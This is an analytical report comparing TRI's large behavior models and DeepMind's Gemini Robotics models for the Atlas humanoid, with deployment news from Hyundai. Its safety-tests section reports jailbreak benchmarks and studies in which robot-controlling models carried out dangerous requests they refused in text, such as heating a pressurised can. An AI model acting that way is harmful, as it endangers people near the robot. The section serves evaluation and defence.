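Training a network involves chance, so a second LBM trained on the same data might do somewhat better or worse. TRI's statistics describe only the networks it tested, and more rollouts of those networks would not measure this variation. The 95 percent confidence level also applies to the comparisons within each task, so among dozens of tasks, a few apparent wins or losses may be flukes.

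### How much data pretraining saved

TRI also fine-tuned the LBM on only part of the demonstrations for each new task. Across the five complex simulated tasks, it matched the performance of a policy trained from scratch with less than 30 percent of the data. The most striking result was on the breakfast table task, where the LBM fine-tuned on 15 percent of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. TRI summarized the reduction as three to five times less data in challenging settings.

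If the same ratio held on Atlas, a job that needed 200 demonstrations from scratch might need 40 to 70. TRI has not shown that the ratio holds for a robot that also has to walk and balance.

The saving depended on the amount of data used to pretrain the LBM. TRI pretrained versions on a quarter of its own tasks, on half, on all of them, and on all of them plus recordings from other laboratories. When it fine-tuned each version on 15 percent of the data for a new task, performance rose with each increase in pretraining data. The other laboratories' recordings helped even though they came from different robots. This supports Boston Dynamics' decision to train the Atlas model partly on TRI's tabletop recordings, although a humanoid differs from a pair of Franka arms more than most of those robots do.

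Broad pretraining helps less as the amount of data for the specific task grows. A car plant that wants Atlas to sort the same parts every day could record thousands of demonstrations of that one job. TRI's results suggest that such a plant would gain less from a general model than a customer who keeps changing the robot's work would.

TRI published the result of each rollout in April 2026, in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), so other researchers can recalculate the success rates and confidence levels. The files also include simulated tests of a pretrained LBM with the scaling error corrected, and of a version trained with flow matching, the objective the team used for Atlas.

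Lin and colleagues wrote in a 2026 study that the coverage of available robot data still limits how far LBMs generalize. To address this, they trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on robot data and other kinds of data together.

### What DeepMind measured

DeepMind's most informative experiments, like TRI's, changed one thing at a time. For example, DeepMind ran the version 1.5 VLA with and without the embodied reasoning (ER) model. Adding the ER model produced a large gain, which suggests that a planner can matter as much as the policy that moves the arms.

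For version 2, DeepMind used one trained model to control both Apollo 2, with two kinds of hand, and a pair of Franka arms with grippers. The website gmagazine reported that the model's success rate with multi-fingered hands ranged from 32 to 92 percent across tasks, and called this the weak point of the release. The product version of Atlas has four-fingered hands, so these scores are more relevant to it than results with two-fingered grippers.

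DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives DeepMind's results for several of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
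| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Gains this large are very unlikely to be luck, even if DeepMind ran only 10 or 20 attempts at each task. But the model's performance is still uneven. DeepMind advertises human-level dexterity, yet the model failed to fold a pair of trousers three times out of five, far more often than a person would.

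Across all types of task, DeepMind reported success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, and robots that worked 20 to 30 percent faster. 智东西 describes the increases in success as relative. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) leaves out that word, which makes the figures easy to misread. A relative gain of 100 percent could be a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, and only the second would interest a factory.

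The 96 percent success rate in the Mercedes-Benz plants is the highest published figure for a Gemini model on a humanoid doing factory work. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind's account doesn't give the number of trials, so outsiders can't calculate the figure's uncertainty. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the Wilson interval is about 80 to 99 percent. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the interval is 94 to 97 percent. Even if the true rate is 96 percent, a robot handling one part a minute would make a mistake about every 25 minutes, which a worker would have to correct.

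Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. The small drop is encouraging, because laboratory results often don't hold up in production. The further training also means that the 96 percent, like TRI's best results, came from a general model that engineers had adapted to one job.

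DeepMind tests the ER model separately, mostly on video. Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached with 57.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 20 percent. It identified when an important event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of one second could make a robot overfill a cup, but it hardly matters when Atlas has finished with one cart and should walk to the next.

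### Safety tests

DeepMind tests safety separately because a robot can succeed at a task and still be dangerous. With version 2 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the ER model as a planner that directs a VLA. Parada said it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts correctly whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the benchmark also covers the robot's payload and reach limits, and decisions about whether to stop or continue.

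If Atlas were given such a test, the planner should refuse a worker's request to lift a 45-kilogram part and hold it for several minutes, because the robot's sustained limit is 30 kilograms. If two similar brackets on the cart both fitted the instruction, the planner should ask which one the worker wanted, because a wrong guess can put the wrong part in a car.

DeepMind also tested how the ER model behaves around people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. It outperformed ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models on benchmarks for noticing people and for following safety instructions. Parada said that stopping when someone comes too close is a key requirement of safety standards for robots that work alongside people.

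Version 2.5 addresses the same problem in the motion layer by adjusting the robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 percent near obstacles and by 43 percent near people. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 43 percent relative gain could take a robot from 30 to 43 percent or from 65 to 93 percent, and neither final rate would be high enough for it to work beside people without other protection.

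DeepMind's conditions of use are more cautious than its announcements. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A 90-kilogram humanoid carrying car parts near workers fits that description. Boston Dynamics may have negotiated different terms, but it would still need safety systems that work when Gemini makes a mistake.

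These tests also leave out much of what makes robots dangerous. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists three gaps in existing benchmarks: faults that occur at a set moment, disturbances during movement, and the full delay between noticing a hazard and stopping a real robot. The delay matters because a planner can make the right decision too late to keep the arm from hitting someone.

#### Harmful instructions

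ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which DeepMind released in November 2026, uses hundreds of prompts to test whether a model resists dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. DeepMind reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that it used to help develop version 2.5, against 82 percent for ER 2. 凤凰网 presents both figures as results on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that DeepMind did not say the 99.5 percent came from that benchmark. In either case, the 99.5 percent figure is not a result for the VLA that moves the robot.

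*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, concludes that models' refusals of unsafe tasks in text do not carry over to robot control. The study tested several leading models, including a Gemini model, on five unsafe tasks as text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. One instruction was to put a can on a burner when the can held compressed air, and another was to put a screwdriver into a toaster.

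In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a low-cost robot arm refused none of 15 dangerous requests. It completed the harmful act four times and failed the other 11 times only because it was clumsy. The sample is small, but even the top of the paper's interval for the true refusal rate, which runs from 0 to 20 percent, is far from safe. The model mentioned the harm in 20 percent of its first messages while controlling the arm, whereas answers to a separate safety check about the same situations named it every time.

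That result supports a design in which one model checks what another is about to do. DeepMind's system already has two models, but the ER model both plans the job and judges whether it is safe, so planning could interfere with its safety judgments in the same way. Boston Dynamics could add a third program that only looks for hazards.

#### Whether comparable tests exist for the LBM

No comparable safety test of the LBM appears to be public. TRI's paper measures success, robustness and the use of data. Boston Dynamics and TRI proposed in 2024 to study safety cases, but have published no results from that work.

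ASIMOV-Agentic would not work on the LBM alone. The LBM outputs only movements, so it cannot refuse an instruction in words or ask which bracket the worker meant. The test would apply to whatever person or program prompts the LBM, and that program could be DeepMind's ER model. Tests of physical behavior would suit the LBM better. Researchers could measure how hard the robot grips, how close it comes to a person, and what it does when a hand enters its path. They could run the same tests on a Gemini VLA.

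The lack of safety results for the LBM is therefore not evidence that it is less safe than Gemini, but it does mean Boston Dynamics would have to do more of the safety work itself if it wanted to put an LBM into a factory.

### Comparing the two families

TRI's results aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's, because TRI compared its LBM with policies trained on a single task, while DeepMind mostly compared each new Gemini model with the one before. TRI made its tasks difficult enough that policies would often fail, so a 50 percent success rate could mean that it had chosen the difficulty well. DeepMind's scores for folding trousers and serving pastries depend on the robot and on the particular trousers, tongs and starting positions. Each company also tested its own model, chose the tasks and decided what to publish.

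No outside laboratory appears to have tested a Gemini Robotics VLA against one of TRI's LBMs. The closest evidence comes from TRI's *VLA Foundry* experiments, in which starting a policy from a strong pretrained vision-language model (VLM) helped a lot. The result is more credible because TRI had no obvious interest in showing that its earlier approach could be beaten. But the improvement came from an Alibaba model and TRI's own robot data, so it supports the general design that DeepMind uses without showing that Gemini is the best model for it.

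The Berkeley project with the Unitree G1 is the most carefully controlled work on Gemini in a humanoid, though it is not fully independent of DeepMind. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every version of the policy they tested, including how far ahead it predicted and when it predicted again, so any difference in the results came from the training. But they compared ways of improving one Gemini model and did not test it against a policy trained only on robot data.

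Different replanning intervals could also make a comparison unfair. The G1 carried out a full 1.6 seconds of movement before using new images, whereas Atlas generally replans after 0.8 seconds. If researchers ran Gemini at the 1.6-second interval and the LBM at the 0.8-second interval, the LBM might recover better from a dropped part only because it received new images twice as often.

### What a fair test on Atlas would need

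In a controlled test, both models would have to operate the same version of Atlas, with the same hands and cameras. Boston Dynamics' model predictive control (MPC) software should do the balancing for both, unless the test is also meant to find out whether Gemini can balance the robot better. Both teams should receive the same Atlas demonstrations. Gemini would keep its web pretraining and the LBM would keep its tabletop recordings, because these are part of what each partner offers. Each team should adapt its own model, since engineers usually get more out of a system they know.

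A fair comparison must also hold the planner constant. If the ER model directed the VLA while a person prompted the LBM, researchers couldn't tell whether the planner or the policy had caused a difference in results. They could instead run both policies under the ER model, and then both with fixed prompts. The results might show that Atlas works best with Google's planner and a policy descended from TRI's, a combination that neither partner has much reason to test.

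The tests should include tasks from the training data, the same tasks with changed parts or lighting, and tasks that neither team knew about beforehand. Web pretraining will probably help Gemini more on the unfamiliar tasks than on the familiar ones. An average score would hide this difference, which matters most to a buyer.

TRI's protocol would transfer to Atlas with few changes. It runs the models in random order from matched starting positions, and the evaluators don't know which model is running. For factory work, they should record not only success and milestones but also the time per part, how often someone had to step in, falls, and how close the robot came to people. To distinguish success rates of 80 and 70 percent, they would need roughly 290 rollouts per model on each task. At three minutes per rollout, including resetting the objects, comparing two models would take about 29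 hours of robot time per task. Ideally the teams would also train each model more than once.

A company with a fleet of robots can afford this kind of test, and Boston Dynamics is in the best position to run it. It helped build the LBM, is working with DeepMind, and has the most to lose from choosing badly. It may already have run such a test privately.

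## What Atlas has done in demonstrations and in Hyundai's plants

Atlas has sorted parts without an operator, both in a Boston Dynamics video and in a Hyundai car plant. At the Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), where Hyundai prepares the robots for factory work, people were still controlling them remotely in September 2026. The evidence comes from videos, press visits and short company statements.

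| Date | What Atlas did | Control | Learned model | Who watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sorted Spot parts from a cart | Autonomous, with three prompts | LBM developed with TRI | The companies' own researchers |
| October 2025 | Sorted roof racks at Hyundai's plant in Georgia | Autonomous | Not reported | CBS's *60 Minutes* |
| By January 2026 | Completed a parts-sequencing proof of concept for Hyundai | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
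| 5 January 2026 | Walked, waved and bent on stage in Las Vegas | Teleoperated | None needed | Audience at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) |
| From June 2026 | Practiced car-plant tasks at RMAC | Teleoperated; no reports of autonomous work | Not reported | Researchers and a film crew |

Apart from the speed-up it reported in 2025, Boston Dynamics appears to have published no performance figures from this work, not even the number of attempts or the time Atlas takes per part.

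### The Spot Workshop video

The uncut video that Boston Dynamics and TRI released in August 2025 shows the prototype Atlas clearing a cart of Spot parts. Atlas took the legs from the cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then picked up face plates, pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and put the plates inside. After emptying the cart, Atlas turned to a blue bin behind it and moved the remaining parts by the handful into a tilt truck.

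The LBM did all this without an operator, although it needed a new prompt for each of the three stages. Researchers deliberately interfered while Atlas was working.

Because the video is uncut, the team cannot have stitched together the best moments of several attempts. The interference makes it very unlikely that Atlas was replaying a fixed motion. So the LBM could do the whole job at least once, but the video doesn't show how reliably, because the team did not disclose how many takes it filmed. If a policy completes the job with probability $p$, the chance of at least one perfect take in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A policy that succeeds half the time has a 97 percent chance of producing a perfect take within five attempts, and one that succeeds a fifth of the time has an 89 percent chance within ten.

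Long jobs are also harder to complete than their individual stages. If each of the three stages independently works 80 percent of the time, the full sequence works 51 percent of the time. At 95 percent per stage, it works 86 percent of the time. Boston Dynamics probably knows the actual success rates, because it used dozens of tasks partly to benchmark its policies.

### Sorting parts in Georgia

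The work for Hyundai began with parts sequencing. The Robot Report wrote in March 2025 that Boston Dynamics was training models for Atlas to do this autonomously. The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Robots to Begin Year-End Production... Focus on AI Training* gave the example of Atlas picking up an engine cover and putting it in exactly the right position. Atlas was also learning to recognize irregularly shaped parts in dark areas of a factory and to respond when something went wrong. Boston Dynamics planned to start a pilot at Hyundai's production sites by the end of the year.

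It kept to that schedule. In October 2025, a research version of Atlas sorted roof racks on its own at Hyundai's plant in Georgia, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*, which drew on CBS's reporting. Boston Dynamics had invited *60 Minutes* to watch Atlas learn factory work, as CBS News reported in *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*.

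On 28 November, The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Begins Deploying Humanoids at Hyundai Motor Plant* reported that a pilot operation had recently begun at the same plant. In January 2026 Crowe wrote that Boston Dynamics had recently completed a parts-sequencing proof of concept for Hyundai. These reports may all describe one project, since they concern the same customer and the same few months, but none makes the connection.

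The October test is better evidence than a company video because outsiders saw it and it took place in the customer's building. But the television crew came by invitation, and a visit cannot show how the robot performed in the weeks before and after. CBS News also reported that Atlas could cartwheel, dance and run with humanlike fluidity. These feats demonstrate the robot's balance but provide very little evidence of whether it can pick the right roof rack several hundred times a shift.

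Hyundai would need to know how often a person has to step in, which a single filmed run can't show. Suppose Atlas handles one part a minute, and each failure stops it for five minutes while a worker fixes the problem. If it fails on one part in 100, one worker could look after at most 21 robots. At one failure in 25, which is the 96 percent success rate that DeepMind reported for Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, one worker could look after at most six. At one in ten, the limit is three.

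Speed matters for the same reason. If a line builds one car a minute, a robot that needs three minutes to sort the roof racks for each car can keep up only if two more robots share the job. A proof of concept normally tests only whether the robot can do the work at all, so it's not surprising that Boston Dynamics had no cycle time to advertise.

The press reports do not identify the model that controlled Atlas in October. It more likely used TRI's method than Google's, because Boston Dynamics had shown an LBM doing similar work two months earlier and the DeepMind partnership was still three months away. But Boston Dynamics could also have trained its own policy for the roof racks.

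### The stage demonstration in Las Vegas

Boston Dynamics gave its first public demonstration of Atlas on 5 January 2026, at CES. The robot on stage was the 2024 prototype, and a person controlled it remotely. Crowe reported that it stood up, walked, waved, spun, bent down, waved again and left. The product version then appeared from behind a curtain. Boston Dynamics also ran autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations at its booth that week, but Crowe did not describe the tasks.

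On the day Boston Dynamics announced that Google's models would direct the new Atlas, it demonstrated an older Atlas on stage under an operator's remote control. The operator was doing what a learned policy would otherwise do, so the demonstration is not evidence about either partner's models. It did show that the robot's motors, balance software and remote connection worked in front of a live audience. Viewers could not have told from the movement alone whether an operator or a policy was in control, because both command Atlas through the same interface.

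### Training at RMAC

Reports give different opening dates for RMAC because it opened in two stages. WardsAuto reported that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, told investors in August that the center had opened in June. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, wrote that pilot operations began in June and full operation began on 22 September, Korean time.

The center is on the Georgia plant's site and is set up like a production hall, with car bodies, shelves of parts and workbenches. Atlas is learning to prepare materials for the plant's logistics and to sort parts into assembly order. Hyundai wants to check how the robots perform there before sending them to a real line.

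Boston Dynamics announced that trainers were teleoperating the robots at RMAC, according to *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026) says the robots working there were not autonomous, but it is an AI-written summary of another outlet's article and may overstate the announcement. Boston Dynamics was describing how it trains Atlas, and it could be testing the resulting policies in the same building. Still, no one appears to have reported an autonomous run at RMAC.

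On 30 September Boston Dynamics released a documentary about the center. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) described a scene in which Atlas stops in front of a car, bends at the waist, and lifts a wheel and tire with both arms. In other scenes it moves parts from a workbench and works around a vehicle with a second Atlas, while researchers stand next to the robots and check monitors.

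Lifting the wheel with a complete robot that kept its balance is a step forward from August 2025, when the team had shown an LBM handling a 22-pound tire only on the test stand without legs. But The Korea Daily did not report whether an operator was guiding the robot, so the scene is better evidence of progress in the body than in the learned behavior. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics also co-produced the film with Bloomberg Media Studios and had an incentive to choose scenes that went well.

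Both partners' methods need recorded demonstrations, and a robot with new hands needs new demonstrations, so heavy use of teleoperation at this stage is not a sign that the project is failing. Boston Dynamics said in the film that physical AI improves with more data and that Atlas has to gain experience outside the laboratory.

More importantly, it is unclear which model will be trained on the recordings. They could be used for an LBM, a Gemini model or a policy that Boston Dynamics develops alone. The Korea Daily's description of software that combines balance, limb movement and an understanding of instructions would fit any of these. Even if a year of work at RMAC produces a very capable Atlas, observers may not know how much Google or Toyota contributed.

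### The robots promised to DeepMind

Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that fleets of the new Atlas would ship to RMAC and Google DeepMind "in the coming months". RMAC clearly received robots, because they appear in Hyundai's photographs and in the documentary. Neither Boston Dynamics nor DeepMind appears to have confirmed that DeepMind received any.

Parada thanked Boston Dynamics in the July announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, which is the best hint that the company has delivered a fleet. But the thanks could also have been for help with DeepMind's Spot demonstration.

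DeepMind probably has at least some Atlas robots by now. Boston Dynamics publicly promised them, the partnership makes little sense without them, and a cancellation would probably have attracted attention. But a late or small delivery could easily have gone unnoticed, and would help explain why DeepMind demonstrated whole-body control on Apptronik's Apollo 2 instead of on Atlas.

By early December 2026, neither Boston Dynamics nor Google DeepMind had publicly shown a Gemini model controlling Atlas, in Hyundai's plants or anywhere else. Some coverage makes the work sound further along than it has been shown to be. In *Our robotic future*, a short profile for *TIME*, Van Houten wrote that the partnership would bring Gemini's models to Atlas, "giving the robot better perception, reasoning, and tool use". That fairly describes the aim, but no published test on Atlas has measured these improvements.

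### Hyundai's plans and the robots at work

Hyundai's plans have become larger and more specific. In April 2025 Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that the group intended to buy tens of thousands of robots, without promising that they would all be humanoids. That November, Boston Dynamics spoke of "thousands" of humanoids at industrial sites within five to ten years. Lee reported that by September 2026 Hyundai planned to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years.

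| Planned date | Plan |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Tests of Atlas at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries |
| 2027 | Move RMAC into a building about ten times as large |
| 2028 | Begin parts sequencing with Atlas at the Georgia plant |
| 2028 | Have the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States |
| 2030 | Extend Atlas's work to parts assembly |
| "Next few years" | Deploy about 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia |

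Reports differ on some of these dates. WardsAuto wrote that Hyundai would expand RMAC more than tenfold by the end of 2026, while Lee and IT之家, reporting after the center's full opening, gave 2027. The Korea Daily wrote that Hyundai had already built the robot factory, but a Hyundai official had told Lee nine days earlier that the group was still planning it.

Part of the capacity of 30,000 robots a year may be for Spot and Stretch. Crowe reported the figure in January as a number of humanoids, but Automotive Logistics wrote of 30,000 robot units, and WardsAuto of "humanoids and other robots".

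Current production seems tiny by comparison. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cited Tech Times for a rate of about four Atlas robots a month in May 2026. This is weak evidence, but a low rate would fit with only RMAC and DeepMind being due to receive robots that year. Four a month is 48 a year, while a factory building 30,000 a year would finish about 82 a day.

No report describes Atlas doing regular production work, where a line depends on the parts it delivers. The robots in Georgia are in training and field tests. Walden Robotics has progressed faster by this measure, since its wheeled robots already do production tasks in a Toyota plant. But those robots don't have to balance on two legs, and Hyundai wants Atlas to do jobs that a robot on wheels may not be able to do.

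Sequencing in 2028 looks like a reasonable target, because Atlas had already sorted roof racks autonomously in 2025 and Hyundai has left more than two years for improvement. Assembly is much harder. A part in the wrong rack slot is easy to correct, but fitting a part to a car requires close alignment and control of force, which the Boston Dynamics and TRI team still listed as a research subject in August 2025. A 2026 Boston Dynamics video, *New Hands*, shows a robot hand threading a nut onto a bolt, the kind of skill that assembly needs, but doing this on a moving line at the line's speed would be harder.

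The number of robots Hyundai installs will also depend on their price. Boston Dynamics reported cutting the cost of some components by 60 to 80 percent between the prototype and the product, and The Decoder reported that the company estimated most customers would recover their investment within two years. That estimate must rest on assumptions about speed and supervision that Boston Dynamics has not published. But Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, thought it could be years before the robots replaced human workers.

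IT之家 reported that Kia's union had demanded a dedicated body to protect labor rights as AI spreads. Hyundai's vice chairman, Chang Jae-hoon, has responded to such worries by arguing that people will still have to run, train and maintain the robots. That is true at RMAC for now, but it would be less reassuring if one person could supervise 20 robots.

### The first test outside the car industry

On 17 November 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, would test Atlas at its major sites. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) called this the robot's first deployment to an industrial plant outside carmaking. The tests will start in early 2027. According to iNews24's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (2026), the companies will look for suitable tasks, begin training for some of them, and work out what performance and safety the factories would require.

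Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries have not disclosed the tasks or the number of robots in their planned Atlas test, according to IT之家's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026). The companies are still looking for suitable jobs, so the trial is exploratory, and it is too early to count GlobalFoundries as a buyer of working humanoids.

GlobalFoundries has a much better-documented history with Spot, which it has used in Vermont for more than four years. Since April 2026, two Spots have patrolled the area beneath the production floor of its Singapore plant. They have covered about 900 kilometers and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. The companies have not explained what counts as a successful mission, but the figures show sustained use over several months. Spot reads gauges and measures equipment temperatures there, while Atlas is meant to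 handle objects, so Spot's success rate does not indicate how often Atlas will succeed.

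## Boston Dynamics' own software and its other research partners

In 2026 Boston Dynamics taught Atlas to lift a refrigerator and perform a trick football kick, apparently without a model from Google DeepMind or Toyota Research Institute (TRI). It also writes its own fleet software, develops reinforcement learning (RL) with the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), and relies on NVIDIA for chips and simulators. It is less clear whether Boston Dynamics trains its own general manipulation models, which could do the same job in Atlas as DeepMind's vision-language-action model (VLA).

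### Movements that Boston Dynamics trains itself

The refrigerator lift is the best-documented example. In *Training a humanoid robot for hard work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain that they began with a simple animation of the movement. They rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge steady in the grippers while simulated pushes disturbed both the robot and the fridge. They trained the policy for millions of simulated hours, with small random changes to the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' strength. The engineers then tried it on the robot and used the results to adjust the training.

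The engineers trained the policy on loads of 50 to 70 pounds, but Atlas also moved a fridge that weighed more than 100 pounds, with loose objects shifting inside. It judged the load mainly by sensing through its joints how its body moved under the weight. They reported that Atlas did this "very consistently", but gave no success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues also criticized the dominant approach of learning from demonstrations. They said robots trained this way rely too much on cameras, touch objects mostly with their fingers, and almost always handle light things. The criticism applies to much of what the large behavior model (LBM) and Gemini Robotics have done in public, so even with a good VLA, Boston Dynamics would probably want its own policy for heavy lifting.

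Shu and Abe worked with a football player to develop the football kick and record it with motion capture, as they describe in *Can football teach a robot to move*. Atlas practiced the equivalent of a year in 24 hours of simulation. Shu and Abe wrote that almost all of Atlas's skills worked on the physical robot at the first attempt, which suggests that the company's simulator is very accurate.

Boston Dynamics is less consistent about how quickly it can add a skill. Its *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid* advertises new tasks in less than a day. Rodriguez and colleagues say that adding a skill in a day is one of their goals and acknowledge that the fridge took longer. Their account is more believable because they did the work.

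According to the company history, in 2024, before the LBM, Atlas used a machine-learned vision model to find things around it, a separate policy to grasp irregular parts, and software to track the part in its hand. The LBM doesn't need these separate programs. If Boston Dynamics has maintained them, it can still use them to handle familiar parts without any partner's model.

In 2025, Boston Dynamics trained Atlas for parts sequencing with both reinforcement learning in simulation and teleoperated demonstrations. This makes it less likely that the large behavior model alone controlled Atlas when it sorted roof racks in Georgia that October, although the company did not specify what each policy controlled.

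### The agreement with the RAI Institute

Boston Dynamics (2025) announced its project with the RAI Institute on 5 February 2025. Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, runs the institute. The two organizations had already developed a reinforcement learning kit for Spot, which researchers used to make the robot run at 5.2 meters per second, a record for Spot.

In the new project, the partners planned to build a shared reinforcement learning training pipeline for Atlas. They wanted to transfer agile movement from simulation to the robot, and to combine walking with handling things like doors and levers. They also planned to study whole-body tasks, such as carrying heavy objects, and promised to publish results from time to time.

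In February 2026, a month after the DeepMind announcement, Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute published *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026), which details one method they used to train Atlas to walk, jog, crawl, breakdance and turn cartwheels by imitating people. Of the 28 authors, 17 worked at the RAI Institute and 11 at Boston Dynamics. They include Scott Kuindersma, who co-led the LBM project with TRI, and Kevin Bergamin, who worked on it, so some of the same people at Boston Dynamics were learning from both TRI and the RAI Institute.

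### How Atlas learned a cartwheel

The process began with a motion-capture recording of a person. Human limbs have different proportions from Atlas's, so software fitted the movement to the robot's body. It matched the direction of each limb, prevented the robot from passing through itself or the floor, and adjusted the timing so that any jump was consistent with gravity. The resulting reference movement was about six seconds long and specified where every joint should be, but not the forces that would keep the robot from falling.

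The policy learned those forces in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot simulator. At each step it received the robot's joint positions and speeds, the rotation of its torso, the direction of gravity, its own previous action, and the next pose in the reference. It used no camera images. It then calculated a correction to each joint:

$$q^{\text{cmd}} = \hat q + \Sigma a$$

Here $\hat q$ is the joint angle in the reference, $a$ is the policy's output, $\Sigma$ sets how large each joint's correction can be, and $q^{\text{cmd}}$ is the joint's target angle. For example, if the reference angle for a knee is 0.90 radians, the scale is 0.3 and the output is −0.5, the command is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 radians. A simple controller at the joint then drives the motor towards that angle. In simulated tests, policies that had to produce the whole angle did worst, because even a small output early in training could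 pull the robot far from the reference.

Most of the reward came from following the reference closely:

$$r_{\text{track}} = \sum_i c_i \exp\left(-\kappa\,\frac{\|e_i\|^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

- $e_i$ is the error in one quantity, such as the joint angles or the speed of the torso.
- $c_i$ is the weight of that quantity in the total.
- $\sigma_i$ is the size of error that the researchers treat as typical.
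- $\kappa$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

If $\kappa$ is 1, an error equal to $\sigma_i$ earns 37 percent of the possible reward, and an error twice as large earns 2 percent. The policy also received a small reward for every moment it kept going, and lost reward for jerky movements or exceeding joint limits.

A cartwheel is hard to learn this way because an untrained robot falls almost immediately and never practices the middle of the movement. Sleiman and colleagues therefore started many attempts partway through, in the parts where the policy failed most often. They also applied an imaginary supporting force to the robot's torso and reduced it to zero as the policy improved. Without this help, the policy took about 20 hours instead of 10 to reach the same performance.

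To prepare the policy for the real robot, the researchers trained it with random pushes, noisy sensor readings, and variations in friction and weight. Training took about 10 hours on one NVIDIA L4, a modest data center chip. They checked the finished policy in a second simulator that ran the robot's own software, then put it on Atlas with no further training. During the real cartwheel, the joints deviated from the reference by 4.8 degrees on average and 39 degrees at most.

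### What this adds to Boston Dynamics' own controller

The paper also compared RL with Boston Dynamics' model predictive control (MPC), the software that balances Atlas while the LBM directs its movements. For this test, the researchers trained one policy on all of Atlas's movements and ran it in simulation. The table gives the average joint error, converted from radians.

| Movement | MPC | RL |
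|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jogging | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand with a turn | Failed | 8.4° |
| Rolling on all fours | Failed | 4.9° |
| Dance | Failed | 5.5° |

MPC requires an advance schedule of when each hand or foot will touch the ground, which the researchers had to estimate from the recordings. Errors in these estimates caused some of its failures. MPC also does not support contact with the knees, forearms or back, whereas the RL policy needs no contact schedule and can use any part of the body.

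The two methods were nearly equal for walking, so a robot carrying parts between a cart and a shelf would gain little from RL unless it slips, has to squeeze into an awkward position, or has to hold something against its chest.

The method has other limits. On the real robot, the researchers used a separate policy for each movement, and they did not test the combined policy on movements it had not been trained on. The policies also assume a flat floor that isn't slippery. None of the Atlas experiments involved doors or levers, so the paper covers only part of what the partners set out to do.

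Sleiman and colleagues plan to connect the policy to a planner that turns a user's command into a movement for the policy to follow. The planner could come from DeepMind, TRI's line of research or Boston Dynamics. If the RL policy learned to follow targets for the hands and feet, it could also replace MPC as the controller beneath a VLA. Boston Dynamics could then change the VLA without retraining the robot to balance.

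### NVIDIA's chips, simulators and models

NVIDIA supplies tools for several layers of Atlas's software. Boston Dynamics (2025) announced in March 2025 that it was building Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, into Atlas. The computer would run large AI models on the robot alongside Boston Dynamics' controllers for movement and manipulation. The two companies were also working on computer vision, safety and security. The announcement covered the prototype, and the January 2026 release on the product version does not name a computer.

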